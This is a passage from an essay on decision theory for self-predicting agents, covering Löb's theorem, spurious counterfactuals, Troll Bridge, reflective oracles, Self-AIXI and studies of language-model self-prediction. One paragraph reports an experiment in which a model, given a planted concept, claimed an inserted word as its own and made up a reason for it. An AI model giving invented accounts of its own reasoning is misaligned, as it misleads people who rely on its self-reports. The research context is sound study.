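One reason is that in logic, "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so it is true whenever A is false. Suppose the diner orders white wine tonight. Then "if she orders red, the restaurant will burn down" is true in this sense, even though ordering red would not cause a fire.

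The other reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for "P is provable", here in Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. By Löb's theorem, if you can prove that P is true if it is provable, then you can prove P:

□(□P → P) → □P

Arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only for sentences P that it can already prove. This is surprising, because the statement sounds like one a sensible reasoner would accept for every P. Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI safety* that if P is a contradiction, the result is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which a system that proves its own consistency is inconsistent.

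The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". Suppose that L is provable. Then arithmetic can also prove that L is provable, and from these two it can prove P. So if L is provable, P is provable. We are given that if P is provable, it is true, so if L is provable, P is true. This is equivalent to L, so we have proved L. It follows that L is provable, and therefore that P is true. The argument relies on three properties of provability that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* calls the Löb conditions. One is that if a sentence is provable, then it is provable that it is provable.

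### How the agent talks itself into $5

Let S be the sentence "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0".

1. Suppose that S is provable.
2. The agent's search is long enough to find the proof. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent takes the 5.
3. The world pays 5, so the first half of S is true.
4. The agent doesn't take the 10. The second half of S therefore has a false "if" clause, so it is true as well.
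5. So if S is provable, S is true.
6. The agent knows both programs, so it can go through steps 1 to 5 itself. This proves □S → S.
7. By Löb's theorem, S is provable.
8. The agent finds the proof and takes the 5.

None of these steps contains a logical mistake. The agent can also prove that if it takes the 10, it gets 10, and this is consistent with S because it doesn't take the 10. Its mistake is to treat a true "if" sentence as information about what would happen if it acted differently. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious counterfactual. According to *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Benja Fallenstein was the first to notice the problem. In that post's example, an agent receives a proof from a malicious source and checks it before acting on it, but checking doesn't help because the proof is valid.

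Since the search is finite, step 7 strictly needs a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) provides one. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) formalises agents with limited proof searches in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Some of its results still depend on an open question about the length of proofs. Levine lists a related open problem, which is how much longer the proof of P can be than the proof that if P is provable, then P is true.

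An agent can have a similar problem even if its code treats the two bills alike. Suppose it looks for any proof about what each act yields, then takes the better act. Its choice depends on which proofs it finds first. If it starts with the shortest, it takes the $10 in this simple world, but Demski and Garrabrant point out that the shortest proof may be spurious if the world's code is harder to analyse.

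### Acts with probability zero

An agent that uses probabilities has the same difficulty in another form. To find out what it can expect from taking the 10, it calculates the probability of each payoff given that act. If it is certain that it won't take the 10, the ratio definition gives

P(payoff | take the 10) = P(payoff and take the 10) / P(take the 10) = 0/0

A perfect Bayesian reasoner gives probability 1 to everything that follows logically from what it knows. If it knows its own code and everything else that affects its choice, it therefore knows its own act, and this formula gives no value to any other act.

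If Hájek is right that conditional credences don't need the ratio definition, the agent could still have one here, but his view doesn't determine what it should be. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) fill such gaps with a "conditional completion". They replace the agent's beliefs with a series of slightly less certain ones, and take the value that the conditional credences approach. In their example, an agent is certain that it and its twin will both cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose it instead gives a small probability ε to both defecting, and ε shrinks to zero. However small ε is, the twin is certain to defect given that the agent defects. With the payoffs used earlier, defecting is then worth 1 and cooperating 2. But we could equally have given ε to only the agent defecting, which would make defecting worth 3. Both series approach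 the same certainty, so the agent's beliefs about what will happen don't determine which act is better.

Experience may not correct a bad value either. Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows this for logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that have not yet been proved or refuted. The probabilities behave like prices in a market, and no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited profits from them without risking unlimited losses. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money and bets that the agent will get very little if it takes the 10. The agent sees the resulting prices and takes the 5. The bet was conditional on taking the 10, so it is called off and the trader loses nothing. The same thing happens in every later round.

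Meulemans and colleagues prove more generally that when agents are unsure about the rewards, any fixed way of behaving can be the best response to some set of beliefs that experience never contradicts. The agent only has to believe that doing anything else would be a disaster.

### Doing whatever you prove you won't do

In the earliest repair, the agent first looks for a proof that it won't take the 5 or that it won't take the 10. If it finds a proof that it won't take one of the bills, it immediately takes that bill. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) credits this "chicken rule" to Vladimir Nesov. The rule uses the same trick as the program Contrary, which does the opposite of what a predictor reports.

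Suppose again that S is provable. The agent can also prove from the world's code that if it takes the 10, it gets 10. It can't get both 0 and 10, so it can prove that it won't take the 10. The chicken rule then makes it take the 10, which makes S false. Since a proof of S would now make S false, the argument from Löb's theorem no longer works, and the agent takes the 10 in the ordinary way. If arithmetic proves only truths, the agent never finds a proof that triggers the rule.

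Benson-Tilsen shows that something like playing chicken may be unavoidable. The agents in this model test the possible payoffs of each act in a fixed order and record the first one they can prove. An agent that first tests whether taking the 5 yields 5 and taking the 10 yields 0 ends up taking the 5. An agent that first tests the highest possible payoff for both acts takes the 10. If it could prove that it wouldn't take the 10, it could also prove that taking the 10 would yield the highest payoff, and it would take the 10 after all. In this model, only starting with the highest payoff guarantees the best result whatever the payoffs are, and that order amounts to playing chicken.

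The drawback is that the agent deliberately keeps itself from knowing something about itself. Benson-Tilsen finds this unsatisfactory and isn't sure that an agent able to edit its own code would keep the rule. The rule is also harder to apply to probabilities. An agent that takes any act to which it assigns probability 0 may end up giving that act only an infinitesimal probability.

A more radical repair is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) argues that the usual logics of knowledge and belief, including those that game theorists use, become inconsistent if agents can form sentences about their own beliefs. Logics of knowledge assume that whatever an agent knows is true, and that the agent knows this. By Löb's theorem, the agent would then know every sentence, including contradictions. The paper offers two logics that avoid the theorem, but any such logic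 must give up some assumption that seemed natural.

### Trying things at random

A real machine can't be certain that its hardware will work, but this uncertainty doesn't remove these problems. If the machine is 95% confident that it faces the five-and-ten problem, the spurious proof still applies within that 95%. A small doubt can also lead to the wrong answer. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, an agent always takes the left path and thinks it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to be a disaster because a damaged agent would do many other foolish things, so it may always go left without having learned anything about the path on the right.

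A better method is to make the agent try each act occasionally, at times it can't predict. This is called epsilon-exploration, after the small probability ε of trying an act at random. In the market above, the trader who bets against the 10 would then lose money whenever the agent tried it, and the agent would learn to take the 10 nearly every time. The drawback is that some acts are too dangerous to try even once.

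Exploration also shows only what happens when the agent acts unpredictably. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its code and wants someone who won't steal. A random theft might go unpunished, since the interviewer can't foresee it and may treat it as a one-off, but an agent whose policy was to steal wouldn't get the job. An agent that learned from its random thefts would wrongly conclude that stealing is a good policy.

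Garrabrant's version is close to Newcomb's problem. Suppose, using invented amounts, that the agent keeps the bill it takes and also receives $100 times the probability a predictor assigned to it taking the $5 bill. The predictor has the same beliefs as the agent, so it can't tell when the agent will explore. When the agent explores, the prediction is the same whichever bill it takes, so the agent earns $5 more by taking the $10 bill. It learns to take the $10 bill nearly every time and ends up with little more than $10 a round. It could have earned nearly $105 a round by reliably taking the $5 bill.

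Causal decision theorists wouldn't call this a mistake, but the agent was supposed to follow evidential decision theory. Exploration, which was only meant to supply values for acts the agent wouldn't otherwise take, has made it choose as a causal decision theorist would.

### Stepping outside the agent

The remaining fix is to stop deriving the value of an act from what the agent believes about itself. The forum post *a possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* does this by considering an agent built to make a given choice. An agent built to take the 10 would get 10, whatever the original agent can prove about its own behaviour.

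This solves the five-and-ten problem, but as a reply to the post points out, it is basically causal decision theory. It treats the act as set from outside and ignores what the act would be evidence for. Benson-Tilsen considers a similar method but sets it aside, because the aim was to understand agents that can do things like recognise copies of themselves by logical deduction. Suppose the agent plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against its own copy, and we evaluate each act by replacing the agent with a program that always takes that act. If we replace only the agent, the copy's code stays the same and defecting looks better. If we replace the copy too, cooperating looks better. The method therefore requires a decision about which parts of the world count as the agent, and the code alone may not settle that.

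Demski and Garrabrant think this is why the right answer seems so obvious to readers of the problem. A reader has already divided the world into the agent and everything else, and can imagine replacing the agent with a different one. The agent has to find that division itself while being part of the world it is dividing.

### Troll Bridge

*Troll Bridge*, by Abram Demski, describes another problem, in which the chicken rule and exploration can themselves lead an agent to choose badly. Demski credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. The agent can cross a bridge, for a payoff of 10, or stay on its side, for a payoff of 0. If it crosses for a "dumb" reason, meaning any reason other than that crossing looks best, a troll blows up the bridge and the payoff is −10.

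Suppose the agent is certain of everything it has proved. It occasionally explores by tossing a coin to decide whether to cross. It also follows a chicken rule: it crosses if it assigns probability 0 to crossing, and stays if it assigns probability 0 to staying. Otherwise it chooses the action with the higher expected utility. Let B be the statement "if I cross this time, I get −10".

1. Suppose that B is provable and the agent has found the proof.
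2. Suppose that it crosses anyway.
3. It expected −10 from crossing and 0 from staying, so it isn't crossing because crossing looked best.
4. It must therefore be exploring, or following the chicken rule. (If its logic is inconsistent, it can prove anything, including that it won't cross, so the chicken rule applies.)
5. In both cases, the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.
6. So if B is provable, B is true. The agent can prove this, so by Löb's theorem B is provable.

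The agent becomes certain that crossing would be a disaster, and stops crossing except when it explores. Yet it would have got 10 if it had crossed because crossing looked best. It ought to allow for some risk that its own logic is faulty. At a 1% risk, crossing would be worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. But it doesn't weigh the risk at all, and would refuse to cross even if the explosion lost it only a millionth of a point.

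Exploration makes things worse because it gives the agent another dumb reason to cross, which step 4 uses, and because every exploratory crossing ends in an explosion. Demski adds that an agent using logical induction might cross safely for a long time, getting 10 each time, and then find the proof and stop. A simple learning program that explores but doesn't reason logically could also do badly, since its exploratory crossings always fail. But if it started with a high enough estimate of the value of crossing, it would keep crossing.

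A commenter finds the agent's reasoning sane. An agent that acts only on proofs would cross only if it had proved that crossing is a good idea. This would mean proving its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do, so it had better not cross. Demski accepts that such an agent can't be expected to cross, but still finds its reasoning suspect. A chess player considering an unusual move should work out what it leads to before deciding that only a fool would make it. Otherwise she might reject a good move as foolish when it looks that way only because she avoids it. The objection is stronger for an agent that can weigh risks, because that agent has no independent reason to think that crossing is foolish.

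Demski concludes that agents need something like the chicken rule to block spurious proofs, but that the rule allows this new kind of bad proof. Another proposal uses the lengths of proofs to judge what would follow from an act. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* raises essentially the same problem for that proposal, using a case with no troll.

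### Uncertainty about one's own act

Several of these repairs make an agent satisfy Levi's weak thesis, which holds that someone who is choosing is uncertain, for each of her options, whether she will take it. The chicken rule stops the agent from proving that it won't take an act, and exploration keeps the probability of every act above zero. Meulemans and colleagues require their agents' beliefs to have a "grain of uncertainty", giving every possible course of events, including the agent's own acts, a probability above zero.

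Levi's reason for the weak thesis was that principles of choice would otherwise never rule anything out. In the five-and-ten problem, the principle does rule out an act, but the wrong one. These agents also need more than Levi required, because he allowed an option to have probability 0 as long as it remained a serious possibility, and the ratio formula would leave the value of such an option undefined.

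Yet uncertainty isn't enough to make the values reasonable. The agent at Troll Bridge gives crossing a positive probability and is still wrong about what would happen if it crossed for a good reason. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes another case, in which a version of AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, predicts its own acts as well as what it will observe. This agent gives every history a positive probability, so its conditional probabilities are always defined. But for some sequences of acts, it fails to learn even a world that repeats each act back to it. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the agent would ever choose such a sequence. A standard adjustment to its probabilities lets it learn any deterministic world.

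People don't seem to need the uncertainty. Someone offered the two bills knows that she will take the $10 and that taking the $5 would get her only $5. Demski and Garrabrant note that she might even think she would have to be blind to take the $5, but this belief does no harm because the $5 still looks worse. Certainty causes trouble only if the agent works out an act's consequences from all its beliefs, including the belief that it won't take the act.

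Levi could reply that his preferred theory avoids this, since it needs only the probabilities of consequences given each option. An agent that starts with "the 5 yields 5" and "the 10 yields 10" will choose correctly. But a programmer has to supply those figures or a method for finding them, and the proof-based agent was an attempt at such a method.

### Whether predicting oneself completely is deciding

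The forum post *On decision-prediction fixed points* argues that prediction and decision are equivalent for an embedded agent. An agent that models itself well enough has to model its own thoughts, so in the limit its prediction amounts to making the decision. Once an agent has decided, it has accurately predicted its act, unless it has weak will. The post connects this with Löb's theorem. If an agent believes that its believing P would make P true, it must eventually believe P. For example, someone who thinks that confidence in her abilities would make her competent may become both confident and competent. There may be many such beliefs, and the post recommends choosing the most productive ones.

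One commenter objects that a person can know exactly what she will do and still wish she would do something else. Another compares people to two agents who share a skull, one who writes blog posts and one who likes lying in bed. The writer may correctly predict that they will stay in bed, but the prediction doesn't get them out of bed. The post answers that weakness of will is a failure of self-prediction, but that seems wrong when someone has correctly predicted her own weakness.

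*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects more directly that proving what you will do isn't the same as doing it. A program might be written to take the 10 if it proves that it will take the 5. If its logic is sound, it will never find that proof, but the example shows that what a program does with a proof depends on its code.

The argument is more convincing for an agent that predicts itself by running through its whole deliberation. If the wine program predicted its order by scoring both wines and picking the higher score, it would already have done everything it does to choose. But a prediction can fully specify an act without reproducing the reasons for it. The woman who trusts her friend's forecast still has to decide to adopt a child, even though she knows that she will.

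Löb's theorem also doesn't let the agent choose the most productive belief. Levine describes a program called FairBot, which cooperates in a Prisoner's Dilemma if and only if it can prove that the other player will cooperate. Two FairBots would both cooperate if they could prove that they both cooperate, so by Löb's theorem they can prove it, and they do cooperate. The five-and-ten agent reaches its self-fulfilling proof in the same way and gets $5 less than it could have. Neither program selects its proof based on how good the outcome would be. The FairBots do well because their code responds to proofs of cooperation, while the five-and-ten agent does badly because its code responds to any proof that favours the 5.

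## Agents that learn to predict their own behaviour

The agents that searched for proofs went wrong because they could deduce their own acts. Other researchers have designed agents that instead assign probabilities to what they will do, revise them as they observe their own behaviour, and still choose. Such a design must first handle programs like Contrary, which does the opposite of whatever a predictor reports.

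### Oracles that sometimes answer at random

In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that programs can consult for answers they may be unable to compute. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes one that takes a program and a number *p*, and answers whether the program's probability of printing "white" is above *p*. The programs may toss coins and consult the same oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above *p* and no if it is below *p*, but it may answer at random if the probability is exactly *p*.

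Suppose Contrary asks whether its probability of printing "white" is above 0.5, then prints "red" if the answer is yes and "white" if it is no. An oracle that always answered yes would be wrong because Contrary would never print "white", and one that always answered no would be wrong because Contrary would always print it. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, Contrary's probability of printing "white" is exactly 0.5, and both answers are allowed. If Contrary asks about 0.6 instead, the oracle answers yes 40% of the time and Contrary prints "white" 60% of the time. Asking twice doesn't help Contrary, because each answer is an independent draw.

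Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a single oracle can meet these conditions for all such programs at once. Finding this oracle means finding a fixed point, as it does for equilibria and accurate self-forecasts. A contrarian whose behaviour changes abruptly at 0.5 would otherwise have no accurate forecast, but the oracle's random answers at that point make one possible.

An agent can use the oracle to choose. Suppose white wine has a utility of 0.7 and red has a utility of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent writes a program that prints "white" with probability (0.7 − 0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.6, and asks the oracle whether this probability is above 0.5. That is true exactly when white is better, so the agent orders white if the answer is yes and red if it is no. This is a roundabout way to compare two known numbers, but it is useful when the utilities depend on other agents who are reasoning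 about this one, because agents that tried to simulate each other would never finish.

These agents value an act by supposing that their output is replaced with that act, as causal decision theorists do. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that they play a Nash equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, each player shows heads half the time, and the randomness comes from the oracle. In Chicken, the drivers' shared oracle determines which of the three equilibria they play.

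An agent of this kind could also ask the oracle about its own action before acting. If it asked about tonight's wine, it would learn that it was going to order white, and would then order white because white is worth more. No ordinary program can reproduce the oracle's answers exactly. For some of these oracles, a program can produce guesses that approach the right answers, but it can never determine how close they are.

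### An agent that expects to go on as before

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, considers every computable world and gives more weight to simple ones that fit its experience. It then plans its whole future, assuming that it will choose the best action at every later step. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) replaces most of this planning with self-prediction. Its agent, Self-AIXI, also gives weights to the policies it might be following.

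Suppose an agent considers two policies equally likely. Under one it orders white wine 90% of the time, and under the other 40%. Its credence that it will order white tonight is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65. If it orders white, its credence in the first policy rises to 0.45/0.65, or about 0.69, and its credence that it will order white tomorrow rises to about 0.75.

For each possible act, Self-AIXI estimates the reward it can expect if it does that act now and afterwards behaves as its weights predict. It then takes the act with the highest value. This act may be better than the one it predicted, and the agent uses it as new evidence about its own behaviour, so its predictions continually adjust to the improvements. Programs such as MuZero do something similar when they search for good moves and then train a network to predict the results of the search.

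The agent doesn't need the 0.65 to compare the rewards for tonight's wine, but it does need it to work out what tonight's order would reveal about its policy. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor point out that one of the original formulas for an act's value leaves out what the act would reveal. They think this was probably unintended, and their own definition includes it. Supposing that it orders white tonight, the agent expects to order white tomorrow with probability 0.75, compared with 0.47 if it orders red. It calculates these probabilities by dividing by 0.65 and 0.35, its credences that it will order white and red tonight.

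Levi could correctly reply that the division only rescales the weights, and that the agent could compare the two policies without it. But anyone who has the weights and knows how often each policy orders white is committed to the probability of 0.65. To avoid that commitment, the agent would have to give up its opinion about which policy it follows, much as the diner has to give up her opinion about tomorrow's headache.

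Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI comes to do as well as AIXI. Judged by the agent's own beliefs about the world, the expected difference between the value of AIXI's behaviour and the value of Self-AIXI's shrinks to zero over time. The theorem has three conditions:

- The true world is among those the agent considers.
- The agent's own policy is among the policies it considers.
- The agent is "sensible off-policy". Roughly, the amount by which it falls short of the best behaviour can't be much larger after the acts it avoids than after the acts it takes.

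An invented example shows why the third condition matters. An agent can take 5 today or save. If it saves, it can spend well tomorrow for 10 or badly for 2, and it is only 30% confident that it would spend well. It therefore values saving at 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4 and takes the 5. If it saved, it would spend well, because it always takes the act that looks best at the time. But it never saves, so its 30% estimate never changes.

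Catt and colleagues only conjecture that Self-AIXI meets the third condition, and Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor write that nobody has shown it for any combination of worlds and policies. Wyeth and colleagues do solve the problem with the second condition, which looks circular because the agent's behaviour depends on its predictions, and the predictions have to allow for exactly that behaviour. In their solution, the agent considers every policy that a program could follow with the help of a given reflective oracle, and its own policy is one of them.

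In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) remove the third condition by making Self-AIXI occasionally act at random. The agent in the example would then sometimes save by accident, see itself spend the money well, and become confident enough to save on purpose. Because it never stops acting at random, it only comes close to the best possible behaviour.

The agent AIQI has no separate model of the world or of its own policy. It predicts the total reward that will follow each act, which depends on how it will behave later. If each step's reward counts 90% as much as the one before and the other settings are chosen suitably, exploring on one step in a thousand is enough for AIQI to eventually get within 0.1 of the best value on a scale from 0 to 1. But its hypotheses still have to allow for its own behaviour, which reintroduces the circularity.

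### One model for the agent and its world

Self-AIXI treats its policy and its world as independent, so it infers nothing about the restaurant when it learns that it tends to order white wine. Meulemans and colleagues drop this assumption. Each of their agents' hypotheses describes a "universe", meaning both how the agent acts and how everything else behaves.

Suppose an agent is about to play the Prisoner's Dilemma with another copy of its program, and considers two universes equally likely. In one, each copy cooperates 90% of the time. In the other, each cooperates 10% of the time. The agent's credence that it will cooperate is 0.5. If it cooperates, it should be 90% confident that it is in the first universe, and so 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% confident that its twin cooperates. If it defects, the figure is 18%. With the payoffs used earlier, its options are worth:

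- Cooperate: 0.82 × 2 = 1.64
- Defect: 0.18 × 3 + 0.82 × 1 = 1.36

So it cooperates. An agent that modelled its policy and its world separately would be 50% confident that the twin cooperates, whatever the agent itself did. Cooperating would then be worth 1 and defecting 2.

In this example I assumed that the twins are alike, but Meulemans and colleagues argue that such beliefs arise naturally. A universe with two similar agents takes a shorter program to describe than one with two unrelated agents, so an agent that gives more weight to simpler universes will expect others to resemble it. They prove that if the true universe is among those the agents consider, the agents approach a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is nearly the best given its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its actions are correlated with other agents' actions. They took part of this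 idea from the "dependency equilibria" proposed in 2003 by Spohn, who had earlier ruled out the kind of probabilities their theory uses.

*Universal AI as Imitation* argues that learning about the world from one's own acts is a characteristic error of systems that learn by watching others. The paper describes an expert's acts as entangled with what the expert knew. Suppose a program has learned from records in which doctors prescribe a strong drug only after seeing a bad test result. If the program now prescribes the drug itself and treats this as it would a doctor's prescription, it will conclude that the patient must be very ill, although nobody has done a test.

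The program's mistake is about where its own act came from. It has no bad test result, so its prescription isn't evidence of one. The twin's case is different, because the two copies really do run the same program. Whether an agent may learn from its own acts therefore seems to depend on whether it has a correct account of how it produces them. (A causal decision theorist will say that it still shouldn't *choose* an act for what the act reveals.)

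This also explains the problem Wyeth and Hutter found with Joint AIXI, which can fail to learn that its world merely repeats its actions. Every action it takes shifts weight towards the hypotheses that best predicted that action, even if they are bad at predicting what the world does next. This would be reasonable if one of the hypotheses described the agent correctly, but none does, because Joint AIXI's choices are harder to compute than anything in the worlds it considers. With a reflective oracle, an agent can be no harder to compute than the worlds it considers, and Wyeth and Hutter think this neatly resolves the problem. They warn that such an agent still has unlimited computing power, so it isn't clear how it would reason about improving itself.

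### When the world responds to the policy

Most learning systems in use don't predict their own acts. A common kind estimates how much reward each act brings and mostly takes the act with the highest estimate. This works when the world responds only to what the system does. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when the world also responds to the system's policy for choosing acts.

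The motivating example is a self-driving car. If the car decided at random each morning whether to drive carefully or aggressively, other drivers wouldn't know which it had chosen, and careful driving would probably work out better. But once people know that these cars are always careful, some will cut in front of them, which makes journeys longer and removes part of the safety benefit.

Newcomb's problem has the same structure. In their version, a predictor knows the learner's policy but not how its random choices will come out. If the learner takes one box with probability *p*, taking one box pays 10*p* on average and taking both pays 10*p* + 5. Its average reward is

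*p* × 10*p* + (1 − *p*) × (10*p* + 5) = 5 + 5*p*

The best policy is always to take one box, for a reward of 10. But at every value of *p*, the learner gets 5 more from taking both boxes than from taking one, so it drifts towards taking both and ends up with a reward of 5.

Bell and colleagues prove more generally that if a learner's policy settles down, if its estimates become accurate, and if it ends up taking only the acts with the highest estimates, then its final policy is ratifiable, meaning that each act it takes is best given that policy. A learner that stops exploring too early can end up with a policy that isn't ratifiable. For example, it might always take one box because it never finds out that two would have paid more.

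Some learners never settle on a policy. In a symmetric Death in Damascus, where survival is worth 10 and travelling doesn't reduce the payoff, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner that nearly always takes the act with the higher estimate can't do that, so it keeps switching which city it favours. A "softmax" learner, which favours the act with the higher estimate only slightly at first and more strongly over time, can do better. Bell and colleagues tested one on a variant in which being caught in Aleppo is still worth 5. If *a* is the probability of going to Aleppo, the expected value of going to Damascus is 10*a* and that of going to Aleppo is 10 − 5*a*, so the two are equal when *a* is 2/3. Over at least 20,000 simulated runs at each setting, the learner reliably found this policy as long as the preference strengthened slowly enough.

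Softmax learners can fail too. The paper constructs a problem with three acts in which the only ratifiable policy is to choose each a third of the time, but a learner close to that policy moves away from it, and its policy almost surely never converges. The same seems to happen in a version of rock-paper-scissors where the reward is −10 for a loss and 1 for a win, against an opponent who plays each move as often as the learner does. In simulations, one kind of learner kept changing which move it favoured, staying with each for longer and longer, though nobody has proved that this goes on forever.

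These learners follow the strong thesis in a sense, since they have values for their acts and no credences about which act they will take. This lowers their reward in Newcomb's problem, because the reward depends on *p* and they don't represent *p*. A learner that estimated the reward for each whole policy could discover the formula 5 + 5*p* and set *p* to 1. Bell and colleagues mention this approach but don't know how practical it is. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) takes their results as a reason to evaluate policies more directly, and tests a small agent that plans for the worst case among a set of possible worlds. Levi needn't object to a learner that sets *p*, because it is choosing *p* and not predicting it.

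In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues test self-reflection using environments that can simulate the agent and respond to what it *would* do in other circumstances. To do well in them, an agent usually has to pay attention to its own hypothetical behaviour.

### Language models that forecast their own answers

A language model that holds a conversation has learned to predict both sides of it, so Meulemans and colleagues regard today's AI agents as practical relatives of their embedded agents. People can also ask a language model what it would do and compare its answer with what it does.

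A correct self-prediction doesn't show that a model has special knowledge of itself, since an outsider who had seen enough of its behaviour might do just as well. Felix Binder and colleagues controlled for this in *Looking Inward* (2024). They trained one model on examples of its own behaviour to predict properties of its responses, such as the second character or whether it would favour a short-term option. They then trained a different model to predict the first one's responses from examples of the first one's behaviour. If self-prediction relied only on the training examples, the first model should have had no consistent advantage over the second.

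Every model Binder's team tested predicted itself more accurately than other models predicted it (p < 0.01). Llama 3 70B, for example, predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted it correctly 31.8% of the time. The team also trained pairs of models to predict each other, so the result can't be explained by one of the two simply being a better predictor. When they changed a model's behaviour with further training, its self-predictions mostly changed to match. But the method worked only for simple properties of short answers and failed on more complex tasks.

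Later results are mixed. In 2025 Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald tested 21 open models that had not been trained to predict themselves. They asked each model about grammar and likely next words, and compared its answers with the probabilities it assigned to the sentences. The answers matched the model's own probabilities no better than they matched those of very similar models. Self-prediction may therefore be something models can learn but don't normally do. The two studies also used different tasks, so they don't strictly contradict each other.

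Two other studies from 2025 asked models about their choices. Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to prefer risky options, using examples that never described the preference, and the models then rated themselves as more risk-seeking. Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained models to choose between things like flats and holidays using randomly generated weights for features such as natural light, so that the models couldn't guess the weights from common sense. The models reported their weights fairly accurately, and training them to report some weights made them better at reporting others. In both studies, the models described general tendencies, which Self-AIXI's weights over policies also represent.

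In a 2025 experiment on whether models can detect their own intentions, Jack Lindsey at Anthropic put an out-of-place word into a model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. When he also planted the word's concept in the model's earlier internal activity, the model more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it. This suggests that the model checks what it was about to say rather than relying only on the text.

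Self-predictions can also affect what a model does. Casey Barkan and colleagues asked models how likely they were to succeed at various tasks and whether to attempt them when failure carried a penalty. All the models were overconfident, though most could tell to some degree which tasks they would fail. Their decisions were roughly rational given their estimates, so most of the bad decisions came from inaccurate self-predictions. But success at a task, like finishing a marathon, isn't an option in Levi's sense.

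In none of these experiments does a model predict a choice while making it. In Binder's experiments, the model predicts its response in one conversation and gives the response in another. Levi allows forecasts of later choices and would treat this prediction like one. Binder's team also suggests that a model may predict its response by working it out internally and then reporting the property they asked about. If so, the model finds out what it would choose by choosing, much as Liu and Price think people do, and another model is at a disadvantage in predicting it because it can't make the first model's choice.

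A closer test would train a model to report its credence that it will choose each option at several points while it reasons about a real decision, then compare the reports with its final choice. Accurate reports would count against the claim that nobody can deliberate and predict at once, at least for machines. Levi and Spohn would still ask what the model had gained by having the credences. Self-AIXI gains a better estimate of what it will do tomorrow, and the agent facing its twin gains a better estimate of what the twin will do.

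## How to treat one's own later choices

An estimate of what you will do tomorrow can change what you should do today. Levi doesn't object to such estimates, because his thesis covers only the options you are choosing among now. But he holds that the same act can be an option in one decision and part of the circumstances in another. So when you make plans, you have to decide whether you are choosing a later act now or can only predict it.

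### Accepting a review one would not write

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) traces the standard example to Holly Smith (1978). A graduate student asks Professor Procrastinate to review a paper he will soon give as a job talk. If she accepts and writes the review, he will get a first-rate job offer. If she declines, he will get mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate offer. If she accepts and doesn't write it, he will get no offer. If she accepted, she would be able to write the review but wouldn't do it.

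Suppose accepting and writing the review is worth 10, declining is worth 6, and accepting without writing it is worth 0. If she treats the writing as part of her present choice, "accept and write" is her best option. If she treats it as something to forecast, she can only accept or decline. Accepting is then worth 10*p*, where *p* is her credence that she would write the review after accepting, so she should accept only if *p* is above 0.6. Since she is nearly certain that she wouldn't write it, she should decline.

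Possibilists hold that she ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best thing she can do. Actualists hold that she ought to decline, because of what would actually happen if she accepted. They are arguing about her obligations given all the facts, whatever she believes, but the two calculations correspond to their positions. A drawback of possibilism is that following it would lead her to bring about the worst result, however high the stakes.

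Actualism seems to excuse her because of her own fault. Some versions also oblige her both to decline and to accept and write, and she can't do both. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter answered this in a 1986 passage that *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes. They argued that if she did accept and write, the reason for declining would disappear, because it would be false that she wouldn't write. That removes the contradiction, but it doesn't help a professor who has to answer the student's email this morning.

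The dispute depends partly on what Procrastinate is able to do. Smith first held that someone is able to do a series of acts if they could do each one when its turn came. She later proposed a stricter test, on which someone is able to do a later act only if they would do it if they now wanted to. Procrastinate fails the stricter test if she wouldn't write the review no matter what she wanted today.

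The stricter test is close to Levi and Spohn's idea of an option as something the agent is sure she will do if she chooses it. On their view, "accept and write" isn't an option for her today, even if she sincerely intends to write, so she may have a credence that she will write the review, just as she may have one about the weather. The strong thesis will apply next week, when she is deciding whether to write it.

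### Naive, sophisticated and resolute planners

Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens and then sail home, but he knows that their song will make him want to stay on their island forever. He can have his crew tie him to the mast, which will be somewhat humiliating but will get him home, or he can sail past unrestrained. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses his case to compare three kinds of planner.

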